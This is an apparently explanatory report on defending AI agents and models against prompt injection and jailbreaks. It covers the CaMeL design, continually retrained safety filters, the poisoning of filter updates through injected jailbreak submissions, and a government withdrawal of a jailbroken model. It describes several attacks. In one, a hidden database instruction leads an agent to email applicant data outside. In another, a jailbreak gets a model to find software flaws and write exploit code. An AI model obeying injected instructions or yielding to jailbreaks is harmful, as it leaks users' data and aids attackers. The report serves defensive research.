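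4. The interpreter labels each piece of information with its source and with who may read it. Before each use of a tool, it checks the labels against a policy and allows or refuses the action.

The labels are there because a correct plan can still be misused. An attacker who can't add an email to the plan might try to get private data into one the plan already includes. A policy can block private data from being sent to anyone who isn't authorised to read it.

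The plan is fixed before the system reads any untrusted text, so new wording doesn't help an attacker add actions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) states that untrusted data can affect which of the plan's existing branches the agent follows but can't create a new one. This guarantee comes from the system's design, so unlike a test score, it doesn't weaken as attackers learn.

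Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the effect on teams of agents in a simulated workplace, with 949 attacked tasks for each model.

| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

The newest models had little room to improve on this test, but Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5's 0% may only reflect the attacks they used. CaMeL still has an advantage with such a model because its protection doesn't depend on which attacks the testers chose.

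### The cost in usefulness

In Ma and colleagues' tests, CaMeL usually reduced agents' usefulness more than any other defence did. On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The drop was smaller, at 13.4 points, for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures happened because the agent had committed to a plan too early. An ordinary agent that finds an unexpected file can open it, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan allowed for that.

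Estimates of how many tasks an AI agent can complete under CaMeL vary widely. In its original evaluation, CaMeL completed 67% of tasks on AgentDojo, according to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025). *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version that stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. The researchers had an interest in the comparison because they had built a rival defence, which completed 59.

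Planning is especially hard for agents that operate a whole computer by looking at the screen and clicking, because the plan has to anticipate every window or error message that might appear. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that plans for these agents averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 on AgentDojo.

### Where the guarantee stops

The original guarantee covers a single agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that it fails when several agents work together. They built a team in which one agent searched a database of job applicants, a second sent messages and a third coordinated them. A separate copy of CaMeL protected each agent. The user asked the team to send a colleague a summary of the applicants, but the database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinator included the database text in its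 request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction from its user and sent the email.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by making agents pass instructions and data to each other separately, after which no attack succeeded in their workplace tests. They also report that CaMeL's interpreter, which their version still uses, sometimes fails to detect that a value depends on untrusted data. A guarantee can therefore hold indefinitely for the system it describes, but the software still needs repairs, and the design needs revising when people connect agents in new ways.

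False data can also do harm without adding any instruction. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that make an attacker's text look like trusted information, such as the name of an email's sender. These attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against leading defences for agents, compared with at most 0.7% for injected instructions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) concludes that separating instructions from data could stop many injections but is unlikely to be enough on its own.

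Simplified versions of CaMeL may not provide the same protection. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a CaMeL-style check on agents that type commands into a computer, and the check left the attack success rate about the same. Like CaMeL, the check used a policy based only on the user's request, but it left out the interpreter and the quarantined model. A regulator who wanted to require this kind of protection would have to specify which parts of the design a product must include.

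### Users who want harmful knowledge

A system can defend against prompt injection by refusing any action that the user's request doesn't call for. This doesn't stop jailbreaks, because the attack comes from the user. Tallam and Miller point out that CaMeL assumes the user's prompt is trustworthy. If a user asks how to make a chemical weapon, the privileged model receives that request as a trusted instruction. Separating the request from untrusted data doesn't help, so the system still has to recognise that the request is harmful.

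Amer and colleagues explain the difference mathematically. Software that can see and block every action before an agent takes it can enforce a ban on named actions without mistakes. If the ban covers bank transfers, the software only has to recognise a transfer, whatever text led to it. When the harmful act is giving someone a piece of text, the software has to judge the text before releasing it, so it has the same limits as any other filter. The reader then acts outside the system, where the operator can't intervene.

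Restricted permissions can still protect a narrow product from its own users. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a customer service chatbot that can only choose from a fixed set of actions, such as linking to the customer's last order or the password settings. No jailbreak can make it explain how to build a weapon, because it can't write its own answers. That protection lasts as long as the set of actions stays the same. A general assistant has to answer questions nobody listed beforehand, so the same restriction would remove most of its value.

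The operator of a general assistant can restrict who may ask about dangerous subjects, for example by answering detailed questions about viruses only for verified researchers. Checking identity doesn't get harder when attackers find new wording for their prompts, but a verified researcher can still pass the answers on, and someone may steal the researcher's account.

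## How well do continually updated safeguards work?

Regular updates keep a filter effective against known attacks and their close variants. One company can now add protection against a new attack within about a day of confirming it. However, updated filters still miss many attacks of an unfamiliar kind. An update meant to block one attack can also block harmless requests, weaken older protections or give an attacker a way to tamper with the filter.

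### The update cycle

An update usually takes six steps.

1. **Detect.** The operator finds an attack that got past the filter, for example through monitoring, customer complaints or published research.
2. **Confirm.** A person or another model checks that the attack works and identifies what the filter missed.
3. **Create examples.** A language model writes many variations of the attack, and the operator adds harmless requests for contrast.
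4. **Retrain.** The operator trains the filter on the new examples, usually together with older ones.
5. **Check for damage.** The operator tests the new version on the new attack, on older attacks and on harmless requests.
6. **Release.** The new version replaces the old one, and monitoring continues.

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) made an early case for this approach in *Rapid Response*. Because no defence had resisted every jailbreak, they proposed that developers focus on detecting new ones and blocking them quickly. They tested several updating methods using one example of each of six jailbreak techniques. The best method retrained a filter on up to 1,000 generated variations per technique. It cut the average attack success rate by 99.6% for the same techniques and by 93.6% for variants the researchers had prepared in advance. Without the generated variations, attacks still succeeded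 about 12% of the time, compared with 1.3% with the full set.

According to Peng and colleagues, developers can rely on this method only if they discover a new jailbreak before many people misuse it and then repair the filter quickly. Each failure also has to be fairly low-stakes, because a later repair can't undo a disaster caused by a single harmful answer.

### How quickly a detector goes out of date

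In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how well a detector performs over time without updates. They assembled about 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones, dated from February to December 2023. Most of the jailbreaks came from a website where users voted for the ones that worked, and the researchers used the votes to estimate each one's popularity on a given day.

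A detector trained only on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Over the whole period it caught 95.8%, with a threshold that blocked 0.1% of harmless prompts. A detector retrained every week caught 99.7% at the same false positive rate. Monthly retraining did as well as weekly retraining in the final month.

The weekly updates needed no human labels after the first month. Each version of the detector labelled the new week's prompts, and the researchers trained the next version on those labels. This worked as well as human labelling because the popular jailbreaks changed slowly. Retraining this way did not help when the researchers supplied only one week of human labels at the start. With the threshold set to block 1% of harmless prompts, the self-labelled detector then caught 97.5% of jailbreaks, compared with 98.0% for a detector that was never retrained.

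Self-labelling also fails when an attack looks nothing like earlier ones. Piet and colleagues tried two kinds of automated attack that were absent from their data, and the updated detector caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that had drawn harmful replies. A separate monitor caught 51% and 79%. When a prompt draws a harmful reply, this monitor replaces the harmful question with ten others and checks whether the model answers those too. Because it tests a prompt's effect rather than its wording, it needs no retraining. But it takes too much computation to run on every request, so it is better suited to finding new attacks for the next update than to blocking them as they arrive.

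The attackers in this study did not adapt to the detector, and all the jailbreaks were single messages written by people. Someone probing a frozen detector would probably find its weaknesses in much less than nine months.

### Six updates to a working product

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that the Chinese company Sangfor, where some of the researchers work, has updated in this way since April 2026. It is a classifier with 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run beside a much larger model with little extra computation. Between April and June, 15 new threats got past it. The automated system dealt with 14 of them, and the study uses six of those as worked examples.

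Three of the six threats were jailbreak techniques, such as rewriting a request in classical Chinese. The other three were subjects the filter had never covered, such as help with gambling. Staff spent about two hours confirming each threat and assembling at least 30 examples. Language models then took about five hours to write 4,000 harmful and harmless training examples, and another three to check and select them. Retraining took about six hours on eight high-end chips. The whole update took 16 hours, or 24 when the filter needed a further round of training. Sangfor's staff had previously needed 40 to 90 hours per threat.

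A filter can fail on an unfamiliar threat by missing harmful requests or by blocking harmless ones. The original filter caught only 43% of harmful gambling requests. It caught 97% of harmful role-play requests but also blocked 67% of the harmless ones. The selection step corrects for these errors by keeping every training example that the current filter gets wrong or is unsure about, and only some of the rest. After the updates, the filter caught about 99% of harmful gambling requests and 98% of harmful role-play requests, and it blocked less than 2% of harmless requests in each category.

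Ming and colleagues report results as F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful requests the filter catches with the share of blocked requests that are harmful. A perfect score is 100.

| Threat, in order of update | Just before its update | Just after | After all six updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese rewriting | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| Misinformation about territory | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
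| Misinformation about physical harm | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Disguise in mathematical symbols | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

The filter kept almost all of its protection against earlier threats. Its scores on six public safety tests also held steady overall, with changes ranging from -0.2 to +3 points. But updating the filter for one threat did little to prepare it for the next. Its score on requests disguised in mathematical symbols rose only from 58.0 to 68.7 over the first five updates, and reached 97.0 only after an update for that threat.

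People still confirmed each threat before an update began and took over when the system failed twice. They took over once, to handle an attack in a language for which the models had little training data and wrote poor examples.

The scores come from fixed test sets, mostly taken from customers' real traffic. No attacker adapted to the filter after each update, so the scores don't show how long the new protection would last. But the filter scored between 92 and 97 on three sets of published attacks that the system had not used for training, which suggests it had learned more than the wording of Sangfor's own examples.

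### Attackers who respond to the update

Two other projects tested updated defences against automated attackers that could adapt to them. In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a filter and an attacker against each other. The attacker started with 50 techniques and built up to 200 by collecting published ones, combining them and revising those that failed. The researchers retrained the filter 20 times on what the attacker produced.

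They saved copies of the attacker and the filter at different stages, then ran the saved attackers against the saved filters. Each attacker had up to 60 tries per request and could change technique after a failure, while the filter stayed fixed. An attacker with 150 techniques succeeded 84% of the time against the filter saved at the 50-technique stage, so a developer who stopped updating the filter at that stage would have had little protection against the later attacker. Later filters resisted the earlier attackers better.

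Qi and colleagues also held back some kinds of attack from both the attacker and the filter. These succeeded 54% of the time against the early filter and 26% against the final one, so the final filter had learned something general. The held-back prompts did not adapt to the filter, so a persistent attacker using the same methods might do better. The DARWIN attacker also beat the published models from two similar projects in 92% to 100% of cases, which shows that training against one evolving attacker doesn't guarantee protection against another.

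*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) updates a set of written rules and leaves the model unchanged. After each task, a separate call to the same model acts as a judge and reads the full record. If the attack succeeded, the system writes a rule describing what to look for and how to respond, and files it with related rules. Before the next task, it adds the most relevant rules to the model's instructions. These updates need no retraining and can take effect on the next request.

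The researchers tested this defence against two automated attackers, AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming, which revised their prompts in response to the defended model's replies. The table gives attack success rates for three open models, with Llama Guard 3, a filter that received no updates, for comparison.

| Model | Attacker | No defence | Llama Guard 3 | Updated rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0% | 97.9% | 17.8% |
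| DeepSeek V4 Flash | X-Teaming | 50.0% | 39.9% | 7.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.3% | 29.3% | 7.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | X-Teaming | 15.6% | 14.9% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K3 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 19.4% | 16.6% | 10.4% |
| Kimi K3 | X-Teaming | 28.1% | 15.6% | 10.5% |

Much of this improvement came from having relevant rules at all, and a smaller part from continuing to add them. In a separate run on GLM-5.2, X-Teaming succeeded 23.4% of the time with no defence, 13.4% when the researchers stopped adding rules after the first 100 harmful requests, and 9.4% when they kept adding them.

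The defence also made successful attacks slower. In one run of 100 requests on DeepSeek V4 Flash, AutoDAN-Turbo typically needed 3 rounds to break the undefended model. With the updated rules, it broke the model on only 10 requests, typically after 11 or 12 rounds. Le and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may help less against attacks that differ greatly from earlier ones, a weakness that Piet and colleagues and Qi and colleagues also found in retrained filters.

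### False positives and lost protections

A filter trained mainly on attacks can treat anything unusual as an attack. To prevent this, Qi and colleagues used nine harmless examples for every harmful one, and disguised many of the harmless ones with the same techniques used in the attacks. The finished filter allowed 80% of the prompts in a test made up of harmless requests that filters tend to block by mistake. That fell to 59% when the researchers left the disguised harmless examples out of the training data, and to 25% when they left out all harmless examples. Both of these versions caught more harmful requests than the finished filter, so a developer who counted only blocked attacks would have preferred a worse filter.

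Written rules can also become too broad. When Le and colleagues gave an agent rules learned from attacks, it refused 5.1% of harmless tasks, up from none. One kind of harmless task required the agent to pay an investigator through a hidden website. The judge wrongly marked such tasks as harmful, which led to rules that blocked similar legitimate work.

Retraining can erase earlier protections too. Ming and colleagues guard against this by training each new version from the original base model on the examples kept from every past update. This also makes a bad update easy to reverse. Piet and colleagues also keep all their earlier data, but point out that the training set, and therefore the cost of retraining, grows with every update.

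Sangfor's release rule allows the score on an older threat to fall by up to 5 points in an update. Because each version is compared only with the previous one, five updates could take a score from 97 to 72 without breaking the rule. This didn't happen, and no score in the main tests fell below 95 after its own update. A fixed minimum score for every older threat would prevent such a decline. Majumdar and Chavan's finite-repair result assumes that earlier protections never weaken in this way.

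### Delay and tampering

The 16 hours that Sangfor needs for an update don't include the time before anyone notices the attack. If staff spotted three examples of a new technique a day, they would need ten days to collect 30, and cutting the update from 16 hours to 8 would hardly matter. They can take examples from their own tests or from published research, so they don't always have to wait for 30 real attacks. But an attacker who keeps a technique private and uses it rarely may never trigger an update.

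A developer could reduce the delay by acting on a single example, as Peng and colleagues did, and using a language model to generate variations of it. That gives each submitted example more influence over the filter, which an attacker can exploit. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) used prompt injection against the update process by hiding instructions inside working jailbreaks. When the system collected these jailbreaks as examples, the instructions made the model that writes the variations fill the training data with text the attacker chose.

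Eighteen corrupted submissions gave the attacker control of about 1% of the training data. In one version of the attack, the retrained filter blocked 98% of harmless questions about professional law. In another, it missed up to 96% of harmful requests that included a theme chosen by the attacker. Huang and colleagues tested a filter from Meta, not a company's live system. They also report that Anthropic uses the Rapid Response method in the stricter safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3.

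Defences partly worked. A model that screened submissions caught about 90% of the corrupted ones. When the researchers had the injection-resistant model MetaSecAlign 70B write the variations, false positives on law questions fell to zero. But the hidden instructions in that test were fixed templates, and Nasr and colleagues had already beaten the same model with adaptive attacks.

Huang and colleagues argue that a rapid update system can't combine speed, broad generalisation and resistance to tampering. Their experiments show that these aims conflict but don't prove that no system could achieve all three. Sangfor gives up some speed by having a person confirm each threat, partly to keep corrupted examples out.

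### Safety evidence that no longer fits

A test result describes the version that the testers used. If a developer replaces the filter every week, last month's result may no longer apply, even if every change was an improvement. The result may also become outdated if the filter stays the same but the model behind it changes.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied filters that read a model's internal numbers instead of the user's text. They set each filter to block 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the model without changing the filter. The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In one comparison the rate fell by at least half, so the filter became more permissive than its operator intended.

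Despite these changes, a common measure of accuracy moved by less than 0.006 in every case. It gives the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, which doesn't depend on the blocking threshold. Suppose a model update raises every score by 0.2 in the fictional example of 1,000 requests from the start of this report. The requests stay in the same order, so the measure doesn't change. But a filter that blocks at 0.7 now blocks everything that used to score 0.5 or more, and its false positives rise from 10 to 49.

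The operator can repair this without retraining by running a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model and choosing a new threshold. In the first nine comparisons, this brought the false positive rate back to its target. But the stored prompts need protection. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of them with carefully chosen harmful prompts, the filter with the new threshold caught less than 2% of harmful requests.

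### Updating a filter and revising a limit

Sangfor replaced its filter six times in the study, but each new version had to meet the same requirement for release: an F1 score of at least 95 on the threat that had prompted the update. The filter provides the protection, and the required score is a safety limit, in this case an adequacy bar. A developer can change the filter every week, or after a particular incident as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5's classifier in 2026, without changing the required level of protection.

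The limit can also change while the filter stays the same. If Sangfor raised the bar to 98 and applied it to all six threats, the final version would pass on the two kinds of misinformation and on gambling, but fail on classical Chinese, role-play and mathematical symbols. The product would be as safe as before, but the company would have to improve it before the next release.

Sangfor also added a new test set for each threat, so the same pass mark covered more kinds of attack by June than it had in April. The mix of harmful and harmless requests in a test also affects what a score of 95 means. The updated filter caught 98.9% of harmful gambling requests and blocked 1.5% of harmless ones, which gave it an F1 score of 98.6. If only 2% of requests were harmful, the same rates would give a score of about 73, because over 40% of blocked requests would be harmless. A rule that fixes the pass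 mark therefore also has to fix the mix, or set separate limits for missed attacks and false positives.

Frequent updates can't show whether the limit is high enough. Sangfor's score won't measure how well its filter handles adaptive attackers until someone adds them to the test, however often Sangfor updates the filter.

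## What happened when the US government judged Claude Fable 5's safeguards inadequate?

Anthropic took Claude Fable 5 offline on June 12, 2026, three days after its release, in response to a US government order. Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon had jailbroken the model. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor, and the two sides had no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before a model must be withdrawn. The government lifted its restrictions 18 days later, after Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique.

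### From release to return

Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity program.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
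| June 9 to 12 | Reports of the Amazon researchers' jailbreak reach US officials |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department restricts foreign access to both models, and Anthropic switches them off for everyone |
| June 26 | The department lets selected organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The department lifts the restrictions |
| July 1 | Anthropic makes Fable 5 available again worldwide |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the order in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government had not published the letter when lawyers began to analyse it. News agencies obtained it, however, and NewsTimes' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) carries a Bloomberg report with the central passage, which required Anthropic to get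 a licence before providing either model to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located".

Lawyers call this an "is-informed letter". It lets the department require one company to get a licence without writing a general rule. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, the department had never before applied export controls to AI models in this way, and the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order applied, for example, to a British engineer in Anthropic's San Francisco office as well as to a customer in London.

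Anthropic suspended access for everyone, although the order didn't require it to cut off Americans. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company did so because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

Lutnick's stated concern was that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026), which relays a Reuters report on the letter. That explains why the government cared who had access, but not how strong Fable 5's safeguards would have to be before foreigners could use it.

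Anthropic says a set of US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on June 26, while *Fable's Return and Fallout* says only government organisations did. In the letter allowing this, Lutnick cited "significant progress" in the talks and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards for security assessments. A second letter, dated June 30 and quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), ended the licence requirement for both models. Lutnick wrote on X that the department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. There was no agreed standard that he could cite the model as now meeting.

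### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

The Amazon researchers had used prompts to get Fable 5 to identify a number of vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker could use. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. This description comes from Anthropic, which reviewed the report with Amazon and the government after the order. According to CNAS, officials had also heard of jailbreaks by researchers at several other companies.

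The government had reasons to act quickly. The administration described its source as a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic said Mythos 5 was better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. If a jailbreak gave the public those abilities, attackers could do serious damage while experts argued about how to classify it. According to CNAS, the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access.

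Anthropic objected that it had received only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. It later tried the same material on less capable models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All of the models it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, could write the same demonstration. There were at least eight of them. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had exposed only routine defensive work and none of the abilities unique to Mythos.

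If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. But matching Fable 5 on the flaws in Amazon's report doesn't show that the weaker models would match it on every flaw the technique might have uncovered in other software. Anthropic also doesn't explain how much guidance it gave the weaker models, and a model finds a flaw more easily when it is pointed to the right code. Officials didn't have these results on June 12.

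The disagreement was over how much danger a narrow jailbreak added. Nobody disputed that people could jailbreak Fable 5, because Anthropic had disclosed at release that AISI had done so.

Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined both the original and the repaired safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department had restricted a model whose original safeguards its own testers rated highly. CAISI's own results would be better evidence than a summary from the company it tested. The independent test in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* can't settle the dispute about June, because FAR.AI ran it after the repair and counted only universal jailbreaks.

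### The repair

Anthropic trained the new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report, and says it blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the service notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. Someone who keeps trying might still get a reply from Fable 5, but Anthropic expects such replies to lack the detail an attacker would need.

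The 99% figure applies to one known technique, so it is weak evidence about the next jailbreak. It also doesn't measure how much danger the repair removed. Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities, so a user whose request Fable 5 blocks may get the same answer from Opus 4.8, unless that model's own safeguards prevent it. To the extent that Anthropic's defence of the original safeguards was accurate, the repair did little for public safety.

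The classifier used for the repair also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, expected this to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defensive work. Anthropic published a percentage for the attacks blocked but none for the additional false positives, so outsiders can't judge whether the tradeoff was worthwhile.

### The safety margin

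Even before the repair, Anthropic had designed Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. Anthropic calls this band of requests the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Suppose harmful requests score at least 0.7 on a classifier's scale from 0 to 1, and the operator blocks everything from 0.5 upward, which leaves a margin from 0.5 to 0.7. A jailbreak that lowers every score by 0.1 lets through requests that used to score between 0.5 and 0.6, which are probably harmless. A harmful request that scored 0.7 now scores 0.6, and the classifier still blocks it. A jailbreak that lowers scores by 0.3 would bring the same request down to 0.4, and the classifier would allow it.

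Anthropic put all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by June 30 in the milder group. By its classification, these jailbreaks got the model to answer requests in the margin, or at worst ambiguous ones, but did not unlock the core harmful behaviour that the classifiers exist to block. On that view, the safeguards would seem to have failed if one counted bypasses, even though a measure of harm would show that they had worked.

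In a follow-up post after the model's return, Anthropic published the categories behind its classifiers. "Dual use" means useful to both defenders and attackers.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to users it has reason to trust |
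| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as part of the margin |
| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates | Allow, apart from some false positives |

Amazon's report doesn't fit neatly into one of Anthropic's risk categories. If other models could find the same flaws, finding them was low-risk dual use, as Anthropic argued. But the report also included a demonstration of an exploit, and Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk. Anthropic argued in its defence that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. The published categories make an exception for flaws that other models can also find, but no similar exception for exploits. Officials couldn't have consulted these categories on June 12, because Anthropic hadn't yet published them.

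The boundary between high-risk and low-risk flaw-finding is relative, and it moves whenever another company releases a better model. It is also hard to apply, because a classifier has to decide whether to allow a search before anyone knows what the search will find. Under Fable 5.1's looser rules, users no longer need a jailbreak to do at least part of what the Amazon researchers did.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

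The same post contains an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which Anthropic was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score, 4, is for output at the level of a human expert, or that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. Output that only an expert could sort into good and bad scores lower.
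- Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted researcher keeps confidential, scores 0.

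The assessor adds up the scores and converts the total into one of five levels: none (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy and well known it is.

Adding the scores can hide important differences. A jailbreak that scores 1 on every axis has the same total as one that scores 4 on capability gain and 0 on everything else, even though the second could give an attacker expert-level help.

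Anthropic allows assessors to raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it because the jailbreak produced one especially dangerous result, such as a new and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software. Other reasons include that no repair is likely soon, or that the jailbreak is more dangerous in combination with others. The rule makes it harder for a company to argue for a lower score when acting on a high one would be expensive.

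The rule doesn't prevent bias in the four scores. By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the capability gain was close to zero, which would make the jailbreak CJS-0. An assessor who thought the technique could also uncover flaws that other models miss would score it higher. The scale would not have ended the June dispute, but it would have focused both sides on what other tools could already do, which testers can investigate.

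Anthropic had an obvious interest in a scale on which scoring stops if its main argument holds. However, CNAS, which was not involved in the dispute, had proposed a similar comparison four days before Anthropic outlined its own.

### Log4Shell at two dates

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in a free software component that many companies used to record their programs' activity. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers take control of servers remotely. Anthropic imagines two cases in which someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find this flaw, one in December 2021 and the other today.

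The example assumes that in 2021 no other tool or model can find the flaw, so Anthropic treats the jailbreak as more severe. To illustrate with invented scores, an assessor might give it 4 for capability gain, 0 for breadth because it finds only one flaw, 1 for ease and 0 for discoverability, for a total of 5. The assessor could then raise the resulting level, because a new critical flaw in widely used software is a listed reason to do so.

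Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same output gives an attacker nothing new. The capability gain is zero, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The rating would be the same even if the technique had since become public, which would raise its discoverability.

The model behaves identically both times, but the level falls because other tools have caught up. The rule against lowering a level doesn't prevent this, because it limits what assessors can do with a calculated score, and a new assessment starts from the tools available at the time.

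Log4Shell is a favourable example for this approach because the tools that caught up include scanners that help defenders find and repair the flaw, so the danger fell. In the Amazon case, the tools that had caught up were other language models, which attackers can use too. A low capability gain then means only that Fable 5 adds little to a danger that already exists. If a developer releases a capable model with poor safeguards, jailbreaks of its rivals' models become less severe on the CJS scale, even though the public is less safe.

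### The Frontier Model Forum's proposal

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, proposed its own rating system. The system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). These criteria correspond closely to capability gain, breadth and ease of weaponization, three of Anthropic's axes.

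Anthropic published one of the two proposals, the CJS draft, just after a dispute about its own model. The other comes from the Forum, which represents several competing developers. A common scale is more useful if rivals accept it, because scoring capability gain requires comparing one company's model with another's. But Anthropic also belongs to the Forum, so neither proposal is independent of the companies whose models would be rated.

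Ferreira likens the Forum's system to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) had already looked to CVSS and two related systems, EPSS and SSVC, for lessons about Anthropic's scale. EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, and SSVC helps an organisation decide how to respond, such as whether to repair a flaw at once or wait. Security teams use EPSS and SSVC because they can't decide what to do from a severity score alone.

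Anthropic has promised to start work on temporary protections immediately when it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks. A government using jailbreak scores would still have to decide which level justifies restricting a model, for which users and for how long.

### Acting without an agreed limit

The Commerce Department acted through export controls, which govern who may receive a technology. The order therefore affected every use of Fable 5, including writing and translation, although the complaint was about hacking. It also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to jailbreak. Mythos 5 still returned first, but only to selected organisations. Officials may have trusted a short list of users more than they trusted classifiers.

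Because there was no rule, the government could also act within three days of the release. If officials had first needed a confirmed severity score, they would have had to wait for testers to reproduce the jailbreak and try it on other models. Anthropic's review took about two weeks. That delay could have been harmful if the technique had unlocked the full abilities of Mythos. But without a stated requirement, Anthropic couldn't know in advance what repair would get the order lifted.

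Other companies couldn't tell what might lead to a similar order against them. Mayer Brown warned of uncertainty for the AI and cloud-computing industries. On June 18, Representative Sam Liccardo wrote to Lutnick that an action against one model raised important questions for the rest of the US industry (*Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). CyberScoop reported that Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the restrictions but saw "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking" in the administration's record.

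The developer usually decides how serious a jailbreak is. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, by FAR.AI head Adam Gleave and co-authors, says that developers listen to outside researchers but dispute the severity of their findings, set their own timetable for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act. In June, the government overrode the developer's judgement. A researcher with the same finding but no access to officials might have waited much longer for a repair.

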